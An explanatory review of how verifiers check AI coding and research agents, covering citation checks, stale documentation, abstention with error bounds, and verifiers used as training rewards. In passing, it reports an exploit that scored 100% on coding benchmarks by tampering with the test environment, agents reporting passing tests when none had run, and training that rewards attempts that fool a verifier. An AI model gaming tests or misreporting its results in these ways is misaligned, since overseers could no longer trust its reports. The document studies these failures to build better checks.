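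In two of its six failures on Terminal-Bench, Agent-as-a-Verifier checked an agent's work against something the agent itself had produced. In one task, the agent had to find the document that was fifth most similar to a query, but it ranked the documents wrongly. The verifier, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, treated that ranking as correct and marked the run as verified because the submitted file matched it. The larger GPT-5.6 Terra avoided this error. In the other task, both models approved a failed attempt to recover a database because they checked its contents against the agent's own repaired copy.

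Running the tests again doesn't help if the agent can interfere with the new run. *Veritas* mentions an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving a single task. The official tests ran in an environment that the agent or its patch could modify, and the graders relied on the output.

### What citation checks miss

An accurate quotation can be irrelevant, as a quotation from Python's documentation of the built-in `format()` would be in the Django case. *PANINI-DR* (2026), which describes a system for research questions, requires evidence to both support the proposed answer and distinguish it from plausible alternatives. This stricter requirement would help with the Django patch, because the verifier would have to show which of the two `format()` functions the code calls.

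A quotation can also be one-sided. Suppose an agent claims that this function returns `None` when a user doesn't exist:

```
1  def find_user(name):
2      if not name:
3          return None
4      return users[name]
```

A verifier could cite line 3, which returns `None`, but only when the name is empty. If `users` is an ordinary Python dictionary, line 4 raises an error for a name that isn't in it. A separate checker that saw only lines 1 to 3 couldn't find this out. Keeping the checker away from the investigator's reasoning protects it from a bad argument, but it also prevents the checker from noticing what the investigator left out.

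Someone therefore has to look for evidence against the claim. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) turns the methods of professional fact-checkers into instructions for AI agents. These require agents to search for counter-evidence and explain how to detect selective quotation. For `find_user()`, that search would mean reading every branch of the function or calling it with a name that doesn't exist.

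Claims that something is missing need different evidence, because there is no passage to quote. Before accepting a claim that an agent never called a certain tool, Sauron checks every recorded tool call. A text search with no matches isn't enough, as with negative claims about code. Even a complete check proves only that the agent didn't call that tool. An agent that never used the "delete file" tool may still have deleted a file with an ordinary command.

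The record may also be incomplete. The document-ranking task required version 1.36.8 of a software library. In the trace of a successful run, a copy of an earlier output had replaced the output of the command that printed the version. Agent-as-a-Verifier, running on Luna, found no output with the version number and marked the run as refuted. According to Terra's review, the agent could have used the right version even if no output showed its number. The revised check confirmed the requirement from other steps in the trace, where the agent had imported the library and loaded the model.

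## Ambiguous specifications, outdated documents and conflicting sources

A verifier can quote a source accurately, read it correctly and still reach the wrong verdict if the source is mistaken, out of date, written for a version other than the one in use, or too vague to cover the case.

### When the specification allows several answers

One issue in SWE-bench Verified concerns Django's `SelectDateWidget`, which lets people choose a date from menus on a web page. The program crashed if a request contained an extremely large year, month or day. The issue didn't specify what the widget should return for such a date, but the benchmark's test accepts only the text "0-0-0". Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that a patch could also return the submitted values, as the widget already does for other invalid dates. That patch would stop the crash but fail the test.

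Suppose an agent claims that the widget must return the submitted values. A verifier can list the readings that the specification allows and check the claim under each one. The claim is "supported" if it is true under every reading, "refuted" if it is false under every reading, and "unresolved" otherwise. This claim would be unresolved if the verifier had only the issue, whereas the claim that the widget must not crash is supported because it is true under every reading. The existing code sometimes resolves an ambiguity in the issue, but in this case it suggests the answer that fails the test.

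Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol look for tasks where a reasonable, correct patch could fail the tests. The models saw the specification and tests but not the repository. Both flagged the same 23% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, although the Pro descriptions are more detailed. Among tasks that earlier evidence had clearly classified, the pair flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the others. Their accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown.

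To check whether the tests flagged in SWE-bench Verified were too strict, the researchers had Claude loosen them, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. This time 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so the researchers also had Claude loosen tests that neither model had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks passed. Some of the 61% are probably wrong too, but the gap between the two rates suggests that many correct patches had failed the original tests.

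Counts of underspecified tasks vary with the definition. *TestJack* (2026) classes 29 of the 113 tasks (26%) in the DeepSWE benchmark as underspecified, because their prompts omit a requirement that most models skip even when they pass the official tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* mentions an inspection of 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, which found that 10% lacked information such as a required name or exact text.

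VERA lowers a reasoning chain's score if the chain assumes one reading of an ambiguous task without saying so. The list of possible readings would be more useful to a developer than the score, because it shows what to ask the user.

### Documentation for another version

SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, used to offer the function `scipy.histogram`. Its developers later removed the function and told users to call `numpy.histogram` from the NumPy library instead. A verifier that opens an old documentation page will still find `scipy.histogram` there and may support a claim that the program can call it.

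Web search doesn't solve this by itself. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) describes a coding assistant that could search the internet but still failed a task that needed a mathematical function. Newer versions of the machine learning library PyTorch provide the function as `torch.special.i0`, but a program that uses an older version has to call `scipy.special.i0`.

A model may make mistakes even when it has the right documentation. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes to Python libraries that were too recent for the 11 models they tested to have learned. Each model had to write a short example that used the changed function. Excluding examples that ignored the change altogether, 43% ran when the models received only a note about the change, and 66% ran when they received the full documentation. The models are old, and newer ones probably follow documentation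 better, but a verifier can have the same conflict between what it learned in training and the documentation it is given.

The safest approach is to find the library's version in the project's settings, open the documentation for that version and check the claim against an installed copy. *LibEvoBench* (2026) counts a function as available in a version only if the documentation lists it and a running copy contains it. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) runs generated code with both an old and a new version of a library. A verifier could do the same to see whether a claim depends on the version.

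### Project documents that have fallen behind the code

A project's own comments can also mislead a verifier. In an example from *LLMCup* (2025), programmers changed what a function returned, but automatically updated comments still said it "returns the list of their names".

Many repositories now also contain instruction files for coding agents, usually called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which agents load at the start of every session. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders in the instruction files of 3,346 open-source projects. They couldn't find about 5% of the paths, but after reviewing samples by hand, they estimated only 2.2% of the mentions were real errors. The rate for README files, which introduce projects to people, was 3.5%.

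In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), an automatic checker found at least one suspected outdated reference in the instruction files of 23% of 356 repositories. This figure counts repositories, so it can be much higher than the share of individual references that are wrong. Ghimire and Damian's projects, for example, averaged 12 mentions each. If each mention had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, about 23% of projects (1 − 0.978¹²) would have at least one error.

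Rules about which parts of a program may use which others were much less accurate. Of 184 such rules, 33 (18%) were already false when they were written, usually because older code broke them, and nearly all of those stayed false. These rules often describe what the team wants the code to become. A verifier that cites "do not import this library" as evidence that no file imports it could therefore be wrong, even if it quotes the rule accurately.

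*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do with an outdated instruction. The instruction file of pyflow, a tool for analyzing Python code, tells agents to run the tests in the folder `tests/ifds`, but the developers moved those tests in July 2026. The researchers added small bugs and asked agents to fix them. The agents used the old folder in 78 of 80 runs.

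In 19 of the 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests at all. The command line still reported success because the agent had piped the output through `tail`, which worked normally. The agents fixed the bug in 79 of the 80 runs, so the mistake mainly added extra steps. A verifier that looked only at the reported status could accept the claim "the tests pass" when no test had run, so it should also check how many tests ran and which ones.

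An outdated specification can lead an agent to write incorrect code. *Codified Context* (2026) describes one for a game's combat system that led an agent to calculate damage from data fields the project had replaced. The code looked correct, and only testing revealed the error.

### Which errors models overlook

Ulfat, Sabit and Hossain (2026), in *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts*, tested whether models notice that documentation and code disagree. Their framework, TRACE, uses 456 Java methods (functions that belong to a class) from 25 projects. For each method, the model sees four things:

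- the Javadoc, a structured comment that explains what the method does
- the signature, which gives its name, inputs and return type
- the implementation, which is the code itself
- the start of a test, which sets up a case but doesn't include the expected result.

The researchers made six altered versions of each method. Three lacked part of the Javadoc, one had an error in the Javadoc, one had an error in the implementation, and one had a Javadoc and implementation edited to contradict each other. The errors and contradictions ranged from obvious to subtle. The signatures and tests stayed the same.

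Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, assessed every version without being told what had changed. They scored each source from 0 to 1, listed any contradictions and ranked the sources by reliability. This produced 22,339 usable answers.

The models were much better at finding errors in the Javadoc than in the code. They reported a contradiction between the two in 6% to 39% of unaltered methods, depending on the model. An error in the Javadoc raised that rate by 55 to 77 percentage points, while an error in the code raised it by only 14 to 43. Some of the contradictions reported in unaltered methods may be real, because the methods came from working projects and the researchers selected them with automatic filters.

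Most models found subtle contradictions harder to detect than obvious ones. GPT-4o, the oldest of the seven, detected 76% of the obvious contradictions and 32% of the subtle ones. Sonnet 4.6 detected 96% and 86%, but it also flagged 39% of the unaltered methods. Ulfat and colleagues conclude that many models rely on clues in the English text and don't work out what the code does in enough detail.

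No model reliably ranked a faulty implementation as the least trustworthy source. This is partly because, when the Javadoc and the code disagree and the test contains no expected result, there may be nothing to show which one the researchers changed. In such a case, a verifier should report the contradiction without saying which source is wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 often detected a contradiction but identified only the Javadoc as wrong. For six of the seven models, stated confidence was also a poor guide to whether the model was right.

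### Which source settles which claim

Suppose that, according to an online shop's documentation, orders of 100 euros or more get a discount. The code applies the discount only if `total > 100`, so an order of exactly 100 euros doesn't get it. The only test uses an order of 150 euros, and it passes.

| Claim | What settles it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An order of 100 euros gets a discount | The code or a run | Refuted |
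| An order of 100 euros should get a discount | The shop's current policy | Supported if the documentation states that policy, otherwise unresolved |
| An order of 150 euros gets a discount | The code or a run, including the test | Supported |
| The tests cover an order of 100 euros | The tests | Refuted |

Each source is reliable for only some claims. The code determines what the program does, and a current specification what it should do. A passing test shows what the program does for a few inputs and what the test's author expected, but the author may have expected something nobody required, such as the "0-0-0" in the Django test.

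When sources conflict, agents often follow whatever text reaches them as an instruction. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the code used another. In one project, the file called for showing messages with `print()`, while the existing code used Python's logging module. Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (with GPT-6 Sol) each had to add a feature to every project.

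The agents followed the file in 90% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway, so an agent can notice a conflict and still resolve it badly. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu attribute this to agents receiving the instruction file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool output, which protects the models from malicious commands hidden in files and web pages. When the researchers added a sentence telling agents to follow the existing code if the documentation disagreed with it, the agents did so in 91% of their choices.

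That sentence worked because the file was the outdated source in every project. It would be the wrong rule for an instruction like "Do not import 'moment'; we are replacing it", an illustration from Ghimire and Damian, because there the team wants to change the old code. The repository's history may show whether the team wrote the rule before or after the code. If it doesn't, the verifier should report both versions and let the developers decide.

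### When nothing settles the claim

If a verifier finds no relevant evidence, it can accept the claim, reject it, or abstain and pass it to a person. Sauron in effect rejects, since it marks undecided criteria as unmet. The best choice depends on how likely the claim is to be false and what each mistake costs. Let *q* be the probability that the claim is false, *M* the cost of a missed error, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *r* the cost of having a person review the claim. The expected costs are:

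- accept: *q* × *M*
- reject: (1 − *q*) × *F*
- abstain: *r*, if the reviewer always gets it right.

For example, suppose that 20% of such claims are false, a missed error wastes an hour of work, a false alarm wastes 10 minutes and a review takes 5 minutes. Accepting a claim then takes up 12 minutes on average, rejecting it 8, and abstaining and sending it for review 5. If a review took 15 minutes, rejecting the claim would take up the least time.

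Reviewing unresolved claims by hand can take a long time, though. Wang and colleagues' verifier left 5,410 claims unresolved in 400 runs, or about 14 per run. At five minutes per claim, a person would need more than an hour to review each run.

### Abstaining with a limit on errors

A judge could abstain only when it is unsure, but this requires a threshold for how confident it must be to give a verdict. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) sets this threshold using cases with known answers. The paper tests the method on general-knowledge questions, with small open models as judges.

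The judge first decides from memory whether an answer is true or false. The software reads the probability *p* that the model assigns to "true" and calculates its uncertainty:

*U* = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

The judge's uncertainty, *U*, is 0.06 when *p* is 0.99, and 0.67 when *p* is 0.6. If *U* is at or below a first threshold, the system keeps the judge's verdict. Otherwise, the system searches the web and the judge decides again using the top three results. If the new *U* is above a second threshold, the system abstains.

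To choose the thresholds, the researchers run the judge on a calibration set, a collection of cases with known labels. For each pair of thresholds, they count the verdicts that the system would give, *m*, and how many of those are wrong, *w*. The measured error rate, *w* ÷ *m*, may be low by luck, so they calculate an upper bound *B* from

P(at most *w* errors in *m* verdicts, if the true error rate is *B*) = 0.05

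If the true error rate were above *B*, the chance of seeing so few errors would be less than 5%. The researchers pick the thresholds that give the most verdicts while keeping *B* within a limit the user has set.

This invented example has 400 calibration cases and a limit of 10%:

| Thresholds | Verdicts given | Wrong | Measured error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 (25%) | 4 | 4% | 8.9% |
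| Medium | 200 (50%) | 12 | 6% | 9.5% |
| Loose | 300 (75%) | 24 | 8% | 11.1% |

The medium thresholds are the best that meet the limit. On 1,000 new cases, the system would decide about 500, with perhaps 30 mistakes, and pass the other 500 to people. The loose thresholds fail even though their measured error rate is below 10%. With ten times as many calibration cases and the same measured rates, the bound on their error rate would fall below 9%, so more labelled data would let the system decide more cases.

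The example also shows a weakness in the method. The 95% guarantee holds for thresholds fixed in advance, but here, trying three thresholds on the same calibration data gave three chances of a lucky result. A simple correction is to divide the allowed 5% by three. None of the three rows then meets the 10% limit, so the system would have to abstain every time.

Badshah and colleagues report the effect of a similar correction. The table shows the share of cases that Qwen3-8B could decide with an error limit of 20% when judging its own answers.

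| Dataset | Memory only | With search | With search, after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 5% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% |

The correction is stricter than necessary, because neighbouring thresholds select almost the same cases. In the experiments, average error rates stayed within the limits without the correction. But a limit of 20% is generous. With a limit of 5% and no correction, the same judge could decide 12% of the TriviaQA cases and almost none of the cases in the other datasets.

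As with VERA, much of the gain the table shows for search came from the prompt. When the researchers used the search prompt on HotpotQA but left out the search results, the judge could still decide 57% of the cases.

The guarantee holds when the calibration cases are independent and come from the same kind of source as the new ones. Changing the task or model requires a new calibration. Changes in search results can also matter, but when the researchers repeated the searches about three months later, the error rates stayed within the limits even though many of the pages had changed.

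It would be hard to collect independent claims about code, because an agent that misunderstands one function may make ten false claims about it. So 400 claims from four runs are much weaker evidence than 400 from separate projects. The limit also applies only to the average. A judge that gets 1% of 450 easy claims and 60% of 50 hard ones wrong has an overall error rate of about 7%, but its verdicts on the hard claims are worse than guessing.

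### Errors in the labels

A calibration set or benchmark is only as reliable as its labels. In Badshah and colleagues' main experiments, another model labeled each answer by comparing it with a reference answer, so the guarantee is, strictly speaking, about agreement with that model.

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for bad labels in 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Each example has a document, a statement and a label for whether the document supports the statement. Four models checked every example. When at least one disagreed with the label and three model judges approved its reasoning, two people examined the example.

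The reviewers examined 344 examples and found that 117 had the wrong label and 159 were ambiguous. Together, these 276 examples make up about 16% of the collection. In one ambiguous case, an annotator would need to know that "United" and "the Red Devils" can both mean the football club Manchester United. In others, it was unclear whether a statement could round 1000.3 to 1000.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the rankings. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth among nine models, behind OpenAI's o1 and two models based on DeepSeek-R1. The comparison excluded the four models that had helped find the errors.

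The 16% doesn't apply to the original benchmarks, because Seo and colleagues had already removed many unclear statements and balanced the labels. It may also be too low for their own collection, since people never examined a wrong label if all four models agreed with it.

Errors on this scale make accuracy figures less informative. A verifier that was always right would disagree with the 117 wrong labels. If it also answered "unresolved" on the 159 ambiguous examples, a benchmark that accepts only two answers would mark those wrong too, and the verifier would score 84%. A less careful verifier could score higher by guessing the annotators' choices.

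## Using the checks to select, correct and train models

Developers can use a verifier's verdicts to choose the best of several attempts, to correct an agent while it is still working, or to reward a model during training. A verifier that works well for one purpose may work badly for another, because the harm done by missed errors and false alarms differs between them.

### What each error costs

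When an agent has made several attempts at a task, a false alarm on one correct attempt does little harm as long as another correct attempt gets a high score. A missed error is usually worse, because the wrong attempt may get the highest score and become the final answer.

When agents use a verifier to correct their work, false alarms do the most harm. If the verifier misses an error, the agent carries on as it would have without a verifier, but if it objects to a correct step, the agent may replace that step with a wrong one. The replays in which agents fixed 89% of the defects linked to a false claim don't measure this risk, because people wrote those corrections and knew they were right.

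In training, a missed error does the most damage because a reward makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned it, including a mistake the verifier overlooked. Some models would be useless as a source of rewards. When He and colleagues had the open-weight model Qwen3-Next-80B judge patches without their method, its F1 for detecting bad ones was 0.032, and it would have rewarded almost every bad patch.

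### Choosing among finished attempts

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) selects patches with a checklist written for each task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository and lists what a good patch should do, giving each item a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 marks every patch as meeting or failing each item, and the patch's score is the weighted share of items it meets. The method needs no official fix and doesn't run the patches.

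The researchers tested it on SWE-bench Verified with 16 attempts per task from each of two older models. The table shows the share of tasks solved by the chosen patch.

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| By running tests that Sonnet 4.5 wrote | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| By a judge that read the issue and the patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| With a checklist written without the repository | 36.6% | 52.8% |
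| With a checklist written after exploring the repository | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfectly, whenever a correct patch existed | 51.4% | 65.6% |

For Qwen3-32B, the checklist beat the plain judge only when its author had explored the repository. Writing a checklist and grading 16 patches cost about $0.29 per task, compared with $0.52 for writing and running tests.

The checklist sometimes found problems that the official tests missed. One patch for the plotting library Matplotlib stopped a crash by returning an empty box whenever a required object was missing, which hid the crash's cause. The patch passed the tests but got a low checklist score. In a sample of patches that passed the tests but scored low, GPT-5 judged 54% of the failed checklist items to be useful criticism. The other 46% included items that required one particular fix when others would also work.

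### Why 93% accuracy may not be enough

With an official fix and the evidence template, Opus 4.5 judged 93% of patches correctly, but half of those patches were correct. Selection is harder when most attempts are wrong. Let *p* be the share of attempts that are correct, *s* the chance that the verifier accepts a correct one and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The share of accepted attempts that are correct is then

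*p* × *s* ÷ [*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

Suppose the verifier is right 93% of the time on both correct and wrong attempts, so *s* is 0.93 and *f* is 0.07. For 10,000 attempts, this gives:

| Attempts that are correct | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Accepted attempts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,650 | 350 | 93% |
| 22.6%, as for Qwen3-32B | 2,102 | 542 | 80% |
| 5% | 465 | 665 | 41% |

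On a task where 5% of attempts are correct, an accepted attempt is more likely to be wrong than right. Making more attempts doesn't change the share of accepted attempts that are wrong.

Averages also don't show how often every attempt at a task fails. Qwen3-32B had no correct patch among its 16 attempts on 48.6% of the tasks. If the verifier's errors were independent, it would have a 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or about 69%, chance of accepting at least one of 16 wrong patches. In practice, attempts by the same model share mistakes, so the verifier would probably accept several wrong patches on some tasks and none on others. Either way, the system needs to be able to reject every attempt. Agent-as-a-Verifier's success on 30 of 36 tasks doesn't test this, because each of those tasks had at least one successful run.

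More attempts can make selection worse if the verifier is poor, because a single wrong attempt with a very high score will be chosen over the correct ones. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect for a model that reads an agent's whole trace and estimates the probability that the patch is right, without looking anything up. Trained on enough data, the model raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved by Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% by choosing among 32 attempts. Versions trained on fewer than 5,000 examples sometimes chose worse as the number of attempts grew.

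### Choosing the next action

Choosing among finished patches requires running every attempt to the end. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) instead compares possible next actions during a single attempt. A small verifier, based on Qwen3.5-4B, scores each command or edit before the agent carries it out. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives, and the verifier chooses the best of three.

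To create the training data, the researchers ran several possible actions from the same point in a task and recorded the results. GPT-5.6 scored the actions using those results, and the small verifier learned to reproduce the scores without the results. In use, the verifier therefore has the results of earlier actions but must predict what the next one will do.

The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified when the agent ran on MiniMax-M2.7, an open-weight model.

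| Method | Tasks solved | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| SWE-Verifier, comparing actions at 3.4% of steps | 77.2% | 1.09 |
| The same method with the untrained Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9% | 1.20 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 comparing actions at every step | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 choosing among three finished attempts | 75.9% | 3.50 |

The gain of 1.7 percentage points is about nine tasks out of 500. Results without a verifier varied by 1.4 points between runs, so some of the gain may be due to chance. The researchers also chose the verifier's threshold using 202 tasks from the same benchmark. Training the verifier mainly reduced how often it asked for alternatives. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose actions were not in the training data, the share of tasks solved rose from 72.6% to 74.3% at 1.13 times the cost. The cost figures exclude the small verifier.

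An agent's last steps on a task may be especially worth checking. In a single preliminary run, MiniMax-M2.7 solved 76.6% of the tasks when it compared actions only while finishing up, which made up 4% of the steps. In four attempts at one task on Astropy, a library for astronomers, the agent repaired the code that reads physical units, and its own checks passed. In two of those attempts, while finishing up, it left a file that the repair needed out of the submitted patch, so the patch failed.

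Zou and colleagues also studied how much information a verifier needs to choose well. They tried three versions of the larger model that scores actions for training, but describe only one case in detail. In that case, the agent had to fix a function in cookiecutter, a tool that creates projects from templates. The function decides whether a web address leads to a Git or a Mercurial repository. There were five possible next actions.

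- The version that saw only the proposed actions chose an edit that fixed the reported addresses but treated unknown ones as Git. The project's tests require an error for those.
- The version that also saw the result of each action chose an edit that gave this error, but gave it for valid GitHub addresses too if they didn't end in ".git".
- The version that saw the results and wrote a checklist first rejected both edits and chose to test the reported addresses again.

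The researchers consider the last choice correct. It avoided two bad edits, but the agent had already tested those addresses and seen the function get both wrong. Yet the checklist version wrote in its summary that they might already work. One case with a debatable right answer can't show whether checklists help in general.

### Correcting a step before the next one

A verifier can also give the model feedback on what is wrong and let it try again. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) does this for questions that require facts from several documents. For example, to find when the writer of "Crazy Little Thing Called Love" died, a model first has to identify the writer, Freddie Mercury, and then find the year he died, 1991.

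The answering model writes one fact at a time, as two things and the relation between them. A separate verifier, trained from Qwen3-8B, checks whether the ten passages supplied with the question support that fact. If they don't, the verifier explains the error and suggests how to correct the step. The answering model can try up to three times.

Five small models answered 3,000 questions from three datasets. On average, they got 76.7% right without a verifier and 85.6% with SAFE. When the models checked their own steps, the average was 75.2%, and four of the five did worse than with no checks. This could be because the models flagged correct steps as errors and replaced them. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the models failed to find their errors or reinforced them.

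The verifier's advice mattered more than its explanations of errors. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 77.9% with explanations alone and 85.4% with advice alone. Without a verifier, the five models scored between 66.6% and 80.7%, but with SAFE they all scored between 84.3% and 86.3%. Kwon and colleagues take this as evidence that the method works with many models, but the scores would also converge if the verifier's advice supplied much of the reasoning.

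SAFE also improved the results of two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini, by about three points each on 300 questions. The main test was easier than ordinary research because the passages contained all the evidence and the researchers had excluded questions without a verifiable chain of facts. When the researchers removed one necessary passage, accuracy was 44.9%, but it rose to 85.8% when a version of the verifier could write a search query for the missing fact. The models sometimes ignored correct advice. Kwon and colleagues describe the added computation as moderate.

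### Rewarding patches without running tests

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. For coding agents, the reward usually comes from running a project's tests, which requires a working environment for every repository. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the tests with a verifier that only reads the repository.

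Dockerless receives the issue, the official fix and the new patch. It writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect or what else it could break. A separate agent searches the repository to answer each question. The verifier then uses the answers to estimate the probability that the patch is correct. It runs on Qwen3.5-9B, which the researchers trained on example investigations whose verdicts matched the test results.

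One patch for Matplotlib fixed the colour of an axis label differently from the official fix. It passed the tests, but the DeepSWE Verifier, which doesn't inspect the repository, gave it 0.035 out of 1. Dockerless found that the patch changed the code for both axes and kept the required behaviour, and gave it 0.996.

Dockerless had an AUROC of 0.810 on 500 patches, half of them correct, for SWE-bench Verified issues. GPT-5.4, which saw the issue and both patches but not the repository, reached 0.759. Dockerless reached 0.783 when it asked no questions and looked nothing up, so searching the repository accounts for about half of the difference.

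Zeng and colleagues first used Dockerless to choose training examples. They collected 16,000 agent runs and trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate the 4,000 that scored highest. The resulting model solved 60.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 58.2% after training on 4,000 random runs and 59.6% before any of this training. They then continued training with reinforcement learning, using different sources of reward.

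| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| DeepSWE Verifier | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |
| Dockerless | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Running the tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

As a reward, Dockerless worked nearly as well as the tests on all three benchmarks, although neither made much difference on SWE-bench Pro. Its verdicts took about 7% of the total time for each attempt. Training on runs without a working environment was less effective for Rust and C, perhaps because the agent couldn't learn from compiler errors.

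Dockerless needs an official fix, so it can reward attempts at old issues that programmers have already solved, but it can't review a patch for a new one. Agentic Rubrics and SWE-RM don't have this limitation.

| | Dockerless | Agentic Rubrics | SWE-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Answers to questions about the repository | A checklist based on the repository | The agent's trace |
| Needs the official fix | Yes | No | No |
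| Tested as a reward | Yes | No | Yes |

A model trained by reinforcement learning with SWE-RM as a source of reward scored three percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified than one trained with test results alone. Test results show only whether a patch passes, while SWE-RM's scores can also distinguish between two failed attempts.

The SWE-RM experiments also show that a verifier can be good at selection but bad for training. Shum and colleagues compared two early versions of the verifier that improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. The agent improved steadily when one version provided the reward, but training became unstable and collapsed when the other did.

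Selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, but training uses the score of every attempt. The version that failed had an AUROC 0.095 lower and was about three times worse calibrated, meaning its scores were further from the actual chance of success. With only two versions to compare, it isn't certain that these differences caused the collapse.

### Rewarding steps that the evidence supports

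Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, rewarded reasoning steps as well as answers. They trained small models to answer questions from several documents. For some questions, the documents lacked a necessary fact, so the right response was "I don't know". The dataset lists the facts each question requires, and a verifier checks whether each reasoning step relies only on those facts.

The reward for an answer is positive if the answer is correct, zero if the model wrongly refuses to answer, and negative if the answer is wrong. When an attempt's answer earns an above-average reward, training reinforces only the supported steps. When it earns a below-average reward, training discourages only the unsupported ones. This avoids reinforcing bad reasoning that reached a correct answer by luck, or discouraging good reasoning because of a mistake at the end.

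The share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during the training of Qwen2.5-7B, but barely changed when training rewarded only correct answers. The table shows how the answers changed, averaged over three datasets. "Correct" includes refusing to answer a question when the documents don't contain the answer.

| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 62.3% | 30.4% | 7.3% |
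| Llama 3.1 8B, answer rewards only | 80.7% | 16.1% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FaithRL | 84.3% | 9.8% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 67.8% | 16.2% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, answer rewards only | 82.8% | 14.4% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FaithRL | 82.4% | 7.3% | 10.3% |

Better-supported reasoning doesn't automatically lead to more correct answers. Llama's answers improved along with the support for its reasoning, but Qwen's didn't clearly improve. FaithRL halved Qwen's wrong answers compared with ordinary rewards, but the model mostly replaced them with refusals to answer questions it could have answered. Adding only the step checks to ordinary training lowered Qwen's correct answers from 82.8% to 77.8%.

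The rise in supported steps also depends on the measure. In a separate analysis of 39,876 questions, Llama 3.3 70B judged Qwen's reasoning before and after training. The number of chains that used all the necessary evidence rose from 10,288 to 15,392, but the number that stayed strictly within the evidence fell from 14,355 to 10,208. Longer chains could explain the fall, since each extra step could go beyond the evidence. Gui and colleagues report that the step checks increased computation by less than 15%. The method would be harder to apply to code, where a verifier usually has to find the relevant evidence itself.

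### Training against a fixed verifier

A verifier's error rate can rise during training even if the verifier never changes, because the model changes what it produces. Suppose that half of a model's attempts are correct. The verifier accepts all of these and rejects most of the wrong ones, but misses one kind of mistake. Suppose also that each round of training doubles the weight of accepted attempts relative to rejected ones. This invented example shows the result:

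| Attempts | Before training | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 86% |
| Wrong and rejected | 45% | 5% |
| Wrong but accepted | 5% | 9% |

The model has improved a lot, but the verifier now accepts 64% of the wrong attempts, up from 10%, because training has removed only the mistakes that the verifier can detect. An accuracy figure for the verifier measured before training would therefore overstate its accuracy afterwards.

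The effect is worse on tasks that the model can't solve, where only attempts that fool the verifier get a high reward. A common training method, which Dockerless uses, makes eight attempts at each issue, subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. When tests set the scores, eight failed attempts all score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. But if a verifier gives seven of the wrong attempts 0.02 and the other 0.05, the division gives that attempt as strong a boost as a single correct attempt would get for scoring 1 when the other seven scored 0.

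Training the verifier on mistakes it handles badly can help. Kwon and colleagues added 848 examples of such mistakes to their first verifier's training data, which raised average accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. In reinforcement learning, developers could keep adding such mistakes from new attempts to the training data, or run the real tests on a random sample of the attempts.

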